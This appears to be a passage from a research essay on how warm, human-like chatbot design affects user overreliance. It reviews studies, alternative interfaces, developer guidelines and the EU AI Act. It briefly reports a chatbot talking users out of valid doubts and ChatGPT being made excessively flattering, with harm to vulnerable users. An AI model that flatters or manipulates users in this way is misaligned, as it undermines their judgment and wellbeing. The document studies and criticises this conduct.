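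Suppose 100 people have a legal question. A specialist tool gives the right answer 95% of the time, but only 30 people can use it. A chatbot is right 85% of the time, and 90 can use it. If the others get no answer, the tool produces 28.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones, and the chatbot 76.5 and 13.5. The chatbot adds 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so it does more good overall unless a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about deportation might do that much harm, though one about a parking fine probably wouldn't.

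This argument supports plain language, which a chatbot can use without a name, a voice or a warm manner. A better argument for warmth is that it may help people ask embarrassing questions they would otherwise not ask. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) studied women who used an LLM chatbot about menstrual health. Some saw it as feminine, which made it easier to ask questions and increased their trust. Participants often cross-checked the chatbot's answers at first and came to trust it later, which is reasonable if the checks went well but could also begin a habit of not checking. The study reports users' impressions, so it does not show that they would have asked a neutral chatbot fewer questions.

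Follow-up questions are another advantage, because a user can correct a misunderstanding without starting again. They help only if the next reply is better. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, people who asked several questions about the cars received correct figures, but some of Liu and colleagues' participants raised a valid doubt and the chatbot persuaded them to drop it.

Defenders can also point out that people ignore good advice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. If warmth makes people more willing to accept answers in general, it could reduce this underreliance. Suppose a user accepts 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the odds ratios from that experiment apply, a warm manner would raise these rates to about 89% and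 67%, although the effect on right answers was not quite statistically significant.

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 90 of 100 answers right | 72 | 5 |
| Warm, same answers | 80 | 7 |
| Trained to be warm, 83 of 100 answers right | 73 | 11 |

If the answers stay the same, a warm manner leads users to accept about eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. But training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate. In Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's tests, it added about seven errors per 100 answers. With that many extra errors, almost all of the gain disappears and the number of accepted wrong answers more than doubles. The defence of warmth therefore works best for a chatbot that stays accurate when it is made warm.

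### Editing out the person

A designer who keeps the chat can try to make it seem less human by changing what the system writes. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects possible edits. It cites eleven earlier papers that proposed such changes, but only five had tested whether the changes made the system seem less human.

They then asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite replies from various language models to make them seem less human or not human at all. Each person edited four of the 700 replies, and each reply went to two people. The researchers sorted the edits, together with those from earlier papers, into 28 types. Some participants removed claims to tastes, for instance by changing "My favorite movie is" to "An iconic movie is". Others replaced "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input", or removed apologies, compliments and questions about the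 user's feelings.

About 80% of the replies seemed human-like in some way to at least one participant, so there is no short list of cues to delete. Participants counted expressions of doubt as human-like too. One edit turned a reply that guessed "maybe" a corgi and "probably" a chihuahua into a flat statement about popular breeds. Removing such hedges would make the system seem less human but could increase overreliance, because Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people agree with a system less often and answer more accurately.

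Participants also saw errors as a human trait, so some corrected the spelling and the facts. Correcting facts is good, but a reply with perfect spelling and a false date might look like the work of a machine that doesn't make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues warn that some edits may backfire. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say it was "a young AI" in those years, which still gives the chatbot an invented past.

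The study produced an inventory but did not measure whether people relied less on the edited replies. Cheng's slides for a lecture at Stanford University report that making a model's tone less human-like did not reduce its performance.

Removing "I" from a chatbot's responses is the best-known way to make it less like a person, but there is little evidence that this reduces overreliance, because Cohn and colleagues found that the pronoun had no general effect on trust. The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues in La Nación that the problem is chatbots' displays of empathy rather than the pronoun.

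Another change is to have the chatbot state that it is an AI. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people in the United States rated simulated conversations between users and AI companions. Ratings of likability and cognitive trust, roughly the belief that a system is competent, were lower when the companion said it was an AI. The paper does not list perceived human-likeness among the lowered ratings, so a reminder may make people trust a chatbot less without making it seem less like a person. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers.

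### Tools without a conversation

Ghosh and colleagues propose more tools that do a defined job, and interfaces with sliders, simulations, rule editors or structured queries. A person comparing mortgages could move a slider for the interest rate and see how the monthly payment depends on the rate she assumes, which a paragraph of advice might not show. Ghosh and colleagues also favour modular systems, whose parts users or institutions can inspect and replace.

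Its examples of this direction are Google's NotebookLM, which organises work around documents the user uploads, and Anthropic's Claude Design, where users edit a generated canvas directly. It leaves testing such alternatives to future research.

Users of task-specific tools have long shown automation bias. In Skitka's study, students followed most of the wrong directives from a flight aid that did one job and had no personality. The radiologists who became less accurate when using a mammogram aid were not using a chat interface either. These studies did not compare the tools with chatbots, so task-specific tools might still cause less overreliance. But a narrow tool can also be right more often, which gives its users more reason to stop checking.

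Two earlier experiments come closer to comparing chat with other interfaces. When the advice was wrong, people using He and colleagues' dashboard kept their correct answers more often than people using the GPT-4 agent, but not clearly more often than people using the menu-driven chat. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants did better on the difficult pair of cars with a search engine than with the LLM tool. Neither experiment isolates the effect of conversation, but together they suggest that people do better with structured information or several sources than with a model's prose, at least when the prose is wrong.

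### Several voices

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the conversation but replacing the single voice with multiple personas. A user who asks a question receives side-by-side replies from, say, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. Because no reply is presented as the final answer, the user has to compare them. The paper sets out eight choices for designers, including how many personas there are, how much they differ, who selects them and whether they change during a conversation.

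Using several personas directly addresses the narrowing of alternatives, but the personas normally run on the same model, so they can share its errors. Suppose four advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. All four are right on 41% of questions (0.8⁴) and all four are wrong on 0.16% (0.2⁴), so when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time. If the four are instead personas that always repeat the same model's answer, they agree on every question but are right on only 80%. A user who takes them for independent advisers will trust a unanimous answer far too much.

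Personas instructed to disagree would avoid false unanimity, but they would also object to correct answers. Users may also read mainly the persona that agrees with them, as users of Sharma and colleagues' search engine opened more articles that supported their own side.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* takes its evidence from related designs. In one study of 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that asked Socratic questions got higher project scores, but this chatbot had a single voice. In another, by Song and colleagues, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. The paper describes these agents as having distinct stances in one place and as homogeneous in another. This matters because a group that agrees may simply apply more pressure. The paper calls for direct comparisons with single-voice chatbots over long periods, and warns that users may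 tire of the personas or learn to ignore them.

The table shows how far researchers have tested each alternative.

| Alternative | Tested on reliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The system" instead of "I" | Only on ratings and stated intention to check | No general effect |
| Neutral instead of warm replies | Yes, by Yazan and colleagues | Less agreement with wrong answers; effect on right answers uncertain |
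| Removing claims to feelings or experience | No | Cheng and colleagues list ways to do it |
| Statement that the system is an AI | Only on ratings, in *CompanionSim* | Lower likability and cognitive trust |
| Dashboard instead of chat | Yes, by He and colleagues | No clear difference from a menu-driven chat; more right answers kept than with the GPT-4 agent |
| Sliders, simulations and modular tools | No | Only proposed |
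| Several personas | No | Only proposed; related work on opinions and learning |

### What developers say

Developers choose a chatbot's manner, and some now publish guidelines for it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that is not in their interest. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, for example when someone wants working code but does not want to learn programming. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) likewise says the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or always agree.

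The test of reflection is sensible for deciding which tasks to hand over, but it isn't enough to decide which answers to check. A user who underestimates the chatbot's error rate may endorse her habit of not checking its answers, even though she would drop that habit if she knew the true rate.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models do behave or how often users accept their errors. According to La Nación, OpenAI made ChatGPT excessively warm and flattering, with disturbing effects on people prone to delusions. The same article reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic wants Claude to remind people who seem too attached that it is not human. Someone who calmly accepts a wrong tax rule probably wouldn't get that reminder, because they would show no signs of attachment.

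Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their systems human-like. Lionel Robert, a professor at the University of Michigan, calls users' dependence "problematic" but "good for business" in Hindi (2025), *Robert*. Peter and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on companies to restrain themselves, and point to OpenAI's work on making its systems more engaging and letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT.

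### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, the task in He and colleagues' experiment. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on their output automatically, and disregard or override that output. Most everyday questions to a chatbot fall outside the high-risk category.

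Awareness is a modest demand, and even Skitka's most effective training reduced only commission errors, so a provider that just added a notice about automation bias might achieve very little. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Article 14 does not yet bind providers.

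Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty starts on 2 August 2026, and the delay for high-risk systems does not affect it.

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI prevents them from mistaking it for a person, but there is little reason to expect this to reduce overreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants knew they were consulting an AI and still followed most of its wrong answers. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that people who know a system has no mind may still experience it as an agent, because they automatically interpret sensible speech as coming from one.

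Peter and colleagues also think disclosure is necessary but not enough. They suggest rating how human-like each system is, so that legislators can set limits for particular uses and age groups, but say that no test yet measures this. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a partial test, which checks models for 14 human-like behaviours over several turns of conversation. Such a rating could help limit emotional attachment, but it could mislead as a guide to overreliance, because COCCO, with its short scripted messages, would presumably have scored low.
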